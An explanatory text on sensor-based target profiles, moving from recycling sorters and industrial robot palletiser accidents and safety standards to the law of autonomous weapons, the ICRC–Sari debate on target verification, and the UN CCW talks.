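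### The buyer's specification

The plant sells what it sorts, and the buyer decides what counts as a correct item. A company that makes clear bottles may treat green bottles as contamination, although both are the same plastic, while a company that makes carpet fibre may want both. The buyer also limits how much of the wrong material a bale may contain.

*Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (2016) defines the two main measures by weight. Purity is the share of the material in a bin that belongs there, and recovery is the share of a wanted material that ends up in the right bin. They correspond to precision and sensitivity, except that heavier objects count for more, so a full half-litre bottle counts for more than twenty empty ones.

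The figures below are invented. Each hour a belt carries 200 kg of plastic bottles and 800 kg of other waste. The buyer pays 30 cents a kilogram for bales that are at least 95% pure and 15 cents for anything less pure.

| Threshold | Bottles ejected | Other waste ejected | Purity | Recovery | Income per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 150 kg | 3 kg | 98.0% | 75% | $45.90 |
| Medium | 180 kg | 9 kg | 95.2% | 90% | $56.70 |
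| Low | 190 kg | 20 kg | 90.5% | 95% | $31.50 |

The medium threshold earns the most because it produces a bale that only just meets the buyer's standard. Lowering the threshold further captures another 10 kg of bottles but halves the price of the whole bale. If a law or subsidy rewarded the plant for keeping plastic out of landfill, the low threshold might be best, even with the same machine and waste.

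Purity, like precision, falls when targets become rarer. If bottles fall to 100 kg an hour and other waste rises to 900 kg, the sorter at the medium threshold ejects 90 kg of bottles and about 10 kg of other waste. The bale is then 90% pure, which is too low to pass.

The plant could send the ejected material through a second, identical sorter. If the two made their mistakes independently, purity would rise to 99.9% and recovery would fall to 81%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because sensors of the same kind often misidentify the same objects. Adding the second machine or slowing the belt to separate the items better also costs money. *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles* therefore treats throughput, the amount sorted per hour, as a third criterion alongside purity and recovery.

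### An electronic-waste sorter

*A.R.I.S* first tested its detector on pictures, where it found 94.1% of the circuit boards, 86.3% of the metals and 56.2% of the plastics. It then ran a 100-pound (45 kg) batch of mixed electronic waste through the machine. The metal output was 89% pure, the circuit board output 85% and the plastic output 79%.

Plastic parts with embedded circuitry caused most of the trouble. Of 608 plastic items in the test pictures, the detector labelled 164 as circuit boards and 20 as metal. Those 164 items would go into the circuit-board bin and lower the purity there. Missing plastics doesn't by itself make the plastics bin less pure, although *A.R.I.S* attributes the lower purity of the plastic output to the detector's low recall for plastics. The 21% of wrong material in that output must have come from objects that were not plastic.

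The picture test measures recall for each object the detector sees, which differs from physical recovery because an actuator can miss. A single small batch in a controlled setting is also weak evidence about a plant that handles tonnes of dirty waste an hour. Companies such as AMP Robotics, Glacier and EverestLabs already supply sorting robots commercially. A buyer could ask for purity and recovery by weight, measured on the plant's own waste.

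### Batteries in the waste

For bottles, a price can balance the errors fairly well. But a baler or shredder can crush a lithium battery, and the damaged cell can overheat and set fire to the paper and plastic around it. For batteries, the sorter has to remove a rare hazard from the stream, and the purity of what it removes hardly matters.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50,000 objects pass each hour and ten of them are batteries. At a high threshold, the sorter ejects 90% of the batteries and 0.1% of everything else, or about 50 other objects. At a low threshold, it ejects 99% of the batteries and 2% of everything else, or about 1,000 other objects. The purity of the battery bin, counted by objects, falls from 15% to 1%. If each wrongly ejected object costs the plant 2 cents, the low threshold costs an extra $19 an hour and catches 0.9 more batteries. By the cost rule for thresholds,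 the low threshold is worthwhile if a missed battery does more than about $21 of damage on average. If one missed battery in 10,000 started a fire costing $1 million, the average damage would be $100.

A low threshold doesn't help when the sensor can't detect the battery. Many batteries are sealed inside toys, toothbrushes and vapes, where a camera can detect only the casing. The plant could add an X-ray sensor, which responds to density, or train the camera system to eject every product that usually contains a battery. The second option changes the intended target from "batteries" to "things that may hold batteries", and the plant would have to accept losing some harmless toys.

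### The man and the box

A sorting or stacking robot can also injure the people who work beside it. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robotics company worker in his forties was checking a palletiser, a robot that lifts boxes and stacks them on pallets, at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, a county in southern South Korea. The robot grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, and he died of his head and chest injuries.

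Police initially believed the sensor had misidentified the man as a box, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* carried the same explanation from the news agencies AFP and Yonhap. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also describes the death as a failure to distinguish the man from the boxes.

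By 9 November the police were giving a different account. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local station, said the robot had no advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), another police official said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. The official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

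The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reports that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. Police were still investigating possible defects at the time. No agency appears to have published a conclusion since, so human error remains a probable explanation from an unnamed official.

If it is correct, the sensor may have worked perfectly, because the man was holding a box. In that case, the fault was in the profile, which required a box but did not require that people be out of reach. More accurate recognition of boxes would not have saved him, although the headline suggests that the plant needed better recognition software.

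"Human error" doesn't explain much either. The man's task was to check the sensor, and holding a box in front of a box sensor is an obvious way to do that. Whatever his reason for carrying the box, the robot had power and he could get within its reach.

### A broken beam in Western Australia

WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes an earlier death that shows the same problem with an even simpler profile. A machine operator at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia entered a robot palletiser's fenced area while the robot still had power and accidentally activated a light sensor. The arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the pickup station.

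This robot's arm started because its light sensor detected something. The sensor could not distinguish one kind of object from another, so the robot did not mistake the operator for a bag of fertiliser.

The factory had a fence, but a gate added after the robot went into service had no guarding, and people could squeeze through a gap in the fence without triggering any safety device. The original designers might have protected every entrance they knew about and still failed to protect this man. Changes to the fence therefore need as much checking as changes to the software.

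### Protection that doesn't depend on recognition

Separate equipment usually protects people from the robot. The robot works in a cell, an area that people cannot enter without stopping it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) lists fences, safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's built-in safety functions among the safeguards for a cell. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening. A scanner sweeps a laser over the floor and stops the robot if anything enters a set zone.

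None of this equipment has to tell a person from a dog or a dropped box. Stopping for anything makes sense because a needless stop interrupts production for a few minutes, while failing to stop for a person may kill them.

Breaking a light beam can start a robot arm at a pickup station or stop it in a doorway. The doorway beam protects people, so engineers design it so that a cut cable or a dead lamp also stops the robot. If the pickup sensor fails, the arm may, at worst, leave a box on the belt or move when nothing is there. The protective equipment has to keep people safe in both cases.

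Engineers also set numerical limits on failure. The previous edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, called for performance level d and category 3, according to the machinery-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, on average, and category 3 means that no single fault may disable the protection.

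A sorting classifier would struggle to reach that level. Suppose it mistook a forearm for a box in one of every 10,000 images and checked one image a second. With a forearm constantly in view, it would make that mistake about every 2.8 hours. The comparison is rough because the performance level concerns failures in the protective circuit, so it would not have counted the gap in the Western Australian fence.

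The safety system's separation from the classifier matters as well as its reliability. If one camera were used both to choose boxes and to detect people, dirt on its lens could disable both functions. Separation also lets the plant retrain the classifier every week, for new packaging or a new buyer, without having to prove again that the robot will stop for a person.

The separation is not always complete, because full pallets have to leave the cell through an opening that people could also use. A light curtain there would stop the robot each time a pallet passed, so engineers often add sensors that briefly switch the curtain off when something triggers them in the order and at the speed expected of a pallet. This arrangement, called muting, is a target profile inside the safety system, similar to the Felixer's rule for recognising a walking cat. A person who rides out on a pallet or walks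 close beside it may match the profile, so the safest layouts leave no room for anyone beside the load.

### Restarting with someone inside

A fence helps only if the robot stays stopped while people are behind it. In September 2026 another palletiser killed a worker in Goseong county, this time at a food factory. Two workers went into the cell to check a fault, according to NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). One came out, thought the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and trapped the second man between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later.

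The standard precaution is lockout and tagging. Everyone who enters the cell puts a personal padlock and a name tag on the power switch, and nobody can restore power until each person has removed their own lock. The labour ministry found that workers had not taken this precaution, according to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026), a report for the Korean broadcaster KNN. The dead man's normal job was driving a forklift. The investigation was still open at the end of September.

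In a similar accident in January 2025, a robotic arm at a food packaging company in Queensland restarted, knocked a worker over and broke three ribs. A court sentenced the company in July 2026, and the summary by OWHSP (2026), Queensland's work safety prosecutor, mentions a lack of isolation.

Accident records suggest that work outside the normal routine is the main danger. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In 52% of them, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, but typically while the worker was doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

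Lee and colleagues classify unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents and want risk assessments to pay more attention to operators' psychology and personal traits. That could help, but the label can lead people to blame a person for a design fault. Pressing reset in 2026 was a mistake, but it would have been harmless if the power switch had been padlocked.

Lockout doesn't suit every task, because someone testing a sensor or teaching the arm a new movement may need it to have power. Industrial robots usually have a manual mode for this, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second and lets it move only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm. If the worker took half a second to react, the arm would travel about 12 cm at this speed, but a metre if it were moving at two metres a second. The published accounts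 of the 2023 death don't establish which mode that robot was in.

### Robots that share space with people

A collaborative robot works close to people, often without a fence. Lee and colleagues describe an electronics factory where operators loaded camera modules less than two metres from a robot with no barrier between them. In place of a fence, the robot can either keep its distance by slowing or stopping as someone approaches, or move so gently that contact does no serious harm.

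The first method requires enough distance for the robot to stop before it reaches a person. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second, and the system needs 0.4 seconds to detect the person and stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm up to 0.4 metres, so the robot must begin to stop while they are at least 1.04 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. In a crowded workshop, the robot might be stopped for much of the day.

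That gives designers a reason to bring recognition back. A camera that could tell people from trolleys would let the robot keep working when a trolley passed. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* proposes using AI to guard the area around an arm. But such a system could miss a person in an unusual posture or an unfamiliar uniform, while a simple scanner would stop the robot for anything. A cautious design would let the camera add stops but never cancel one the scanner had triggered.

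The second method depends on what the robot is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot carried tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a serious wound from a blade, so nobody can call the arm safe without knowing the tool and the task.

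A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it. For remote-controlled demolition robots, CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* relays advice to define a risk zone for each machine, attachment and task, and to redefine it as the work proceeds. It says nobody should enter the zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power. It also suggests radio tags that warn when a worker gets too close, but these protect only people who wear them.

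A the robot on a public street can't be kept away from everyone, so it has to detect whatever is in front of it. Clean glass is hard for sensors to detect, and in March 2026 two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Even a simple rule like "stop for anything" depends on the sensor detecting the obstacle.

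### What the 2025 standard asks for

ISO published a thorough revision of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the whole installation, from design to disposal. The summary of Part 1 from iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025) calls the robot an "incomplete machine", because the hazards also depend on the tool, the load and the surroundings. A factory can therefore install an arm dangerously even if the arm satisfies Part 1.

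The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative applications, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. This fits the screwdriver experiments, since the same arm may be safe to work beside in one job and unsafe in another. The revision moves guidance on such applications from a separate document into the main standard.

Safety functions that the 2011 edition only implied are now explicit requirements. According to the American standards body ANSI, Part 1 also now divides robots into two classes with different requirements for the reliability of safety functions, and includes a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It has new rules on operating modes and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an intruder who could alter a speed limit or a protective zone could remove the protection without touching the fence.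 On 7 September 2026, the European Union recognised both parts as harmonised standards under its machinery law.

Part 1 of the standard excludes service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover delivery robots. Both parts exclude military and law-enforcement uses, where a machine may be intended to use force against people rather than avoid touching them.

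## Can a lawful military target be written as a sensor profile?

A light curtain stops a robot when anything breaks the beam, so it doesn't have to recognise a person. A weapon that finds its own targets can't be that simple, because it has to strike some things and spare others that may be beside them. The law of war separates lawful targets from everything else partly by facts that no sensor measures, such as what an enemy commander plans to do with a bridge. A few lawful targets, such as a working air-defence radar, come close to fitting a sensor profile, but buildings, ordinary trucks and people fit one much less well.

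### What the law asks of an attacker

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and wants new rules for autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, applies three existing rules to them.

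Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

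Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

| How the object qualifies | Example | What makes it a target | What a sensor could detect |
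|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, warship or military radar | It is military equipment | Its shape, heat, sound or radio signals |
| Location | A hill | Its position matters to the fighting | Its height, which was the same before the war |
| Purpose | A bridge | Enemy forces are about to cross it | The bridge, but not the plan |
| Use | A hotel | Troops are staying there for now | The building, and perhaps the vehicles outside |

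A hotel full of troops may look like any other hotel, and it can stop being a lawful target without any visible change. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

Objects that are military by nature are easier to describe. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon tuned to the sound, shape and course of one type of enemy submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike families fleeing in similar trucks. Even a tank has to meet the second half of the definition. Destroying a burnt-out tank may bring no military advantage, but the tank might still match a profile based on shape.

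### Fighters who stop being targets

A soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. It does not specify a single signal for surrender: France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to aim one. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave erratically in pain or move towards the enemy for help.

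Civilians can lose their protection too, but only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but remains protected if the aim is personal gain, even though the theft would look the same on camera in both cases.

Better software may reduce some of these difficulties. A network could learn to recognize many ways of surrendering, and some lawyers think the whole objection is a technological one that better machines may overcome. The thief's motive is harder, because it doesn't appear in the image. A human guard can't see it either, but can hold fire and find out more. The ICRC accepts that people already find such judgments difficult, and argues that nobody can reduce them to numbers in a target profile.

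The number of weapons also matters. An army that attacks people with large swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may breach a separate rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC's case for new limits has five premises:

1. An autonomous weapon acts on a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle.
2. Whether a particular person or object is a lawful target depends on circumstances that can change quickly.
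3. The user doesn't choose, and probably won't know, what will trigger a strike or exactly when and where.
4. People must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine.
5. Once the weapon is active, it strikes without human intervention, so people have to decide beforehand.

The ICRC concludes that when users activate the weapon, they must make sure that every strike it could make will be lawful. They must consider whoever or whatever might trigger it, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and account for changes they could reasonably foresee. If a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the ICRC would call that an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon hit only troop carriers.

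Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts when the weapon is activated, and compares this with the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine. Other lawyers think the attack starts only when the weapon selects a target or applies force.

Nobody can assess every possible strike if the possibilities are endless, so the ICRC wants a treaty that keeps them few. It would ban two kinds of weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC thinks is likely to include weapons that use machine learning, along with certain swarms. The other is any autonomous weapon that people design or use to target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would:

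- allow only targets that are military objectives by nature
- limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes
- confine use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- require a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible, or otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

These limits resemble much of today's practice. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Landmines are the major exception. But armies are starting to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places, and the ICRC wants to set the limits before this expansion goes further. It points out that the most successful weapons bans were adopted before armies had used the weapon in battle,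 as with blinding lasers in 1995.

The first three premises are hard to dispute because they largely restate what an autonomous weapon is and how the law defines a target. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### Verification in four parts

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, rejects that premise. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines one duty in Additional Protocol I, under which the people planning or ordering an attack must take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this verification into four parts:

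- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether such a thing is a military objective
- individuation, which means confirming that this very object is the target.

The central distinction is between characterising a type of object as a military objective and individuating, which means identifying a particular object as one of that type. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but as Sari writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that doesn't settle whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

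The treaty's wording supports this reading, because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked" rather than to types of objective. Courts have read it the same way. In the *Strugar* case, which concerned the Yugoslav shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991, the defence asserted that enemy troops might have been inside. The judges did not accept this as enough. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

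In a planned NATO attack, different people carry out the four parts at different times. Analysts find a possible target, build a file on it and test the intelligence. A headquarters then decides whether the object in the file is a lawful target, sometimes weeks before the attack. In the final step, individuation, someone has to confirm just before anyone fires that the object in view is the one in the file.

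When a person launches an autonomous weapon to look for targets, there is no particular object to confirm yet. The weapon has to single one out after launch. Sari concludes that the duty to verify must continue after activation, and so must the duty to weigh civilian harm, because nobody can estimate the harm from a strike without knowing what is around the target.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might share the work. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, attacks air-defence radars. Its user can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It circles an assigned area and compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile signals. When it finds a match, it dives at the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

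Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided munition with a camera and software that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like. In normal use, a pilot picks the target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael lets users set the policy on whether a weapon may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target. Sari imagines a weapon of this kind searching an area by itself for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, and choosing among the targets it finds.

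| Part of verification | Harpy | A SPICE-like weapon searching by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects signals | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence required; the weapon compares signals | People set the confidence required; the weapon compares images |
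| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which must also track the object until it strikes |

The Harpy's profile is unusually close to the legal category. People have decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, and the weapon detects the transmission that shows a radar is active. If the radar's operators switch it off, it no longer fits the profile and the weapon aborts.

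The camera-guided weapon relies on visual features typical of artillery, such as a long barrel or a certain outline, which a crane or a decoy might share. People can test how well those features separate guns from other vehicles, but the results may change with the terrain, as they did when the Felixer moved from the desert to Tasmania. If the weapon adjusted its own profile during a mission, it would be changing a legal definition that people had approved.

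The Harpy's sensor profile closely fits the rule of distinction, but it does not cover proportionality. As Sari describes it, the weapon looks for a matching signal, and that signal would be the same whether the radar stood in an empty desert or beside a block of flats. The radar would be a military objective in both places, but attacking it beside the flats might be disproportionate. Somebody has to check in advance that there are no flats nearby, or give the weapon another way to detect them.

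### How sure must the attacker be?

Before launch, people set the confidence that a match must reach. This is a decision threshold, and the law doesn't supply an agreed number for it. An older ICRC commentary tells attackers to seek more information "even if there is only slight doubt", which many lawyers consider unrealistic in war. Sari collects several other answers from national military manuals:

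- Britain's gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial".
- Norway's requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- France's and Spain's require "reasonable certainty".
- The American one requires an honest belief, held in good faith, that goes beyond speculation. It adds that being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target.

Norway's standard is the easiest to express as a threshold, since it means a probability above 0.5. But a high match score does not guarantee that probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a profile matches 95% of rocket launchers and only 0.1% of lorries. In an area with ten launchers and 100 lorries, 9.5 launchers and 0.1 lorries would match on average, so a match is about 99% likely to be a launcher. If the area had 10,000 lorries instead, ten lorries would match on average, and the probability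 would fall to about 49%.

The same weapon with the same settings would therefore meet Norway's standard in the first area but not in the second. If the launchers leave the first area before the weapon arrives, any match will be a lorry. The commander needs to know roughly what else is in the area and how quickly that could change. This need supports the ICRC's limits on area and duration, whether or not a machine may lawfully select individual targets.

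Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake, instead of a fixed threshold. That resembles the break-even rule for sprayers and raises the same worry about people, because a more valuable target would justify a greater chance of hitting a civilian by mistake. A fixed threshold would prevent that, but it could forbid an attack most people would think reasonable.

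### Judging every possible strike

Sari objects that the ICRC's rule, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. If people must make every legal decision before activation, but individual targets have to be singled out afterwards, no user could comply. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli law professors, do argue that such weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC would ban only some of them and restrict the rest.

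The ICRC could answer that users don't always need to know which object the weapon will strike. If a commander activates a weapon over a patch of sea where everything that could trigger it is an enemy warship, the commander can't tell which ship the weapon will hit but can be confident that the ship will be a lawful target. When every member of a set is a lawful target, the commander can satisfy distinction by judging the set as a whole. The ICRC's limits are a way of creating such sets.

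The answer weakens as time passes. A merchant ship may sail into the area, or one of the crews may surrender. The ICRC itself requires attackers to keep gathering information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It also holds that the attack begins at activation. Sari therefore argues that something must still be collecting and evaluating information after activation, and that in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine must do this.

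But a person could do some of it. The ICRC wants a supervisor who can switch the weapon off. A supervisor who learned that a merchant ship was approaching could switch it off without having to approve each strike. This is easier for the crew of a warship, whose defensive guns are on board, than for someone who launched a weapon two hours ago and has no radio link to it.

Sari argues more convincingly that technical tasks can't be neatly separated from legal ones. The ICRC lets machines perform certain technical tasks but reserves decisions about lawfulness for people. When a Harpy compares a signal with its library, it applies a rule written by people to a particular case. That comparison is a technical task, but it is also part of the legal duty to verify.

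That doesn't show that a machine can apply every rule well, as Sari accepts. In Sari's view, if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. Sari would let a machine handle all four parts only if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians.

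The two positions would often lead to the same decision today. A Harpy sent against radars in an area without civilians could satisfy both, if its users had good grounds for believing no civilians were there. With current technology, neither would permit a weapon to search a city for requisitioned trucks. The ICRC would still forbid this if the technology improved, but Sari would not. They also differ over weapons aimed at people, which the ICRC would ban on ethical as well as legal grounds. Sari's argument concerns the duty to verify and doesn't address the ethical objection.

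### What to do after activation

If some legal duties arise only when the weapon has found a target, Sari sees three ways to meet them.

The weapon could return control to a person and send its sensor data, so that the person could judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. This takes time and requires a connection that the enemy has not jammed. Sari thinks the delay would defeat much of the purpose of using such a weapon, which is true against an incoming missile but less so against a parked radar. If the person also chose the specific target, the weapon would no longer be acting autonomously, at least for that strike.

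Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgments a weapon would need to assess proportionality itself. Better software would not be enough, because the value of a target depends on the wider campaign. Destroying a radar may offer a large advantage while aircraft are on their way to bomb something behind it, but much less if commanders have cancelled the raid. A weapon that had not received news of the cancellation would overestimate the advantage.

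Designers could also program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack might harm civilians, so that it never has to weigh that harm against a military gain. This is the least demanding option, but the weapon must still detect civilians. If it had to recognise them by appearance, it would sometimes miss one, and the rule would not protect that person. A stricter design would disengage for anything near the target that it could not rule out as civilian, much as a floor scanner stops a robot for any object, but it could still miss someone indoors or out of view.

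The weapon would also have to disengage for civilian property, because proportionality counts damage to buildings and vehicles as well as injuries. It might rarely strike in farmland or a town. An enemy who knew the rule could park a civilian car beside each radar. (The law forbids using civilians to shield military targets, but some armies do it anyway.) Sari acknowledges that this option would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. It would restrict the weapon little where civilians and their property are absent, which is where the ICRC would allow the weapon anyway.

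The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require commanders to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person intervene or allow a warning to civilians. An army can't excuse its failure to take a precaution by saying that its autonomous weapon acted too fast to allow it.

### Does current law require a human decision?

Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify on people, but this does not determine which steps they must carry out themselves. Sari finds nothing in the provision that requires a person to perform any of the four parts, and cites several lawyers who agree. One of them, Tim McFarland, finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete any step in targeting. Another, Marco Sassòli, argues that planners may be far from an attack in time and place if they set the limits within which the machine attacks and make sure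 it has the information it needs to apply them.

In 2016, Richard Moyes, whose work on target profiles introduced this subject, argued that the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" require human legal judgment about each specific target at the time of the attack. This is stricter than the ICRC's view, under which people can make the judgment in advance for a set of possible targets.

Another objection comes from the rules on doubt. Damian Copeland, who has written a book on the legal review of autonomous weapons, notes that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" seem to describe human thought. Sari replies that a machine can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence score falls below a set level. That works if the score is reliable. If the weapon gave something unfamiliar a high score, as the weed classifier did with the seedling, it would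 strike when a person would have hesitated.

American policy also does not require a person to choose each target. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari cites, does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, and the appropriate level depends on the circumstances. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

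Under those definitions, a munition like the SPICE-250 would be semi-autonomous when a pilot assigns it a particular vehicle. If the air force's policy allowed it to pick a substitute when that vehicle had gone, the same munition would probably count as autonomous.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

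The experts spent much of their time on what it means to select a target. Their chair dropped the word "identify" from the draft definition in May 2025 and restored it that December. According to Sari, the draft of 5 June 2026, which went to the final session, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the person operating them. Under this draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people wrote its target profile in advance, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose the specific target or group of targets.

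The June draft calls for human judgment suited to the situation and the weapon, but does not require constant direct control. Several delegations complained that this was too vague. The draft also requires the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The draft raises the dispute between Sari and the ICRC again where it tells states to operate these weapons under a chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". The phrase could mean that a person must answer for the assessment, or that a person must carry it out. Sari urged the experts to adopt the first meaning, because the second would in effect prohibit weapons that the rest of the draft permits.

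The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By then more than 70 states supported using the draft as a basis for negotiations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticizes the final text for not fully reflecting the progress in the talks but considers it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

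The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer to negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish with a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold takes as a sign of broad support for international controls.

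The conference did not adopt that plan. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had set no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A later meeting could still adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, but any member could block that too.

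## Does it help if a person must confirm the target?

Much of the legal dispute over autonomous weapons disappears if a person confirms each target before the weapon strikes. The machine then only cues, which means it proposes or highlights a target and leaves the decision to a person. Cueing can also work on a farm when waiting does little harm. A weeding robot could send the farmer photos of doubtful plants in the evening, because the plants will still be there in the morning. The number of errors the person prevents depends on what they can find out that the machine has not already used.

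### Three places for a person

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains the usual terms, which describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop". The practical difference is what happens if that person does nothing.

| The person's role | Usual name | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | In the loop | The machine waits | A drone operator who has to press "target" |
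| Supervises and can veto | On the loop | The machine acts | The crew of a warship with automatic defensive guns |
| Approves only the definition, beforehand | Out of the loop | The machine acts, and nobody can stop it | A buried mine |

A veto works only if the person can use it in time. The driver of a camera-guided sprayer can stop it only after it has sprayed a plant by mistake, so stopping it protects only the rest of the field. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have a supervised automatic mode for attacks too fast for a person to respond to. The supervisor can stop such a weapon from repeating a mistake but may be too slow to prevent the first one.

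The terms also mean little unless the task is specified. Scharre and Horowitz list finding, tracking, identifying, cueing, prioritising and selecting targets as separate functions, and a machine may do some of them while people do the rest.

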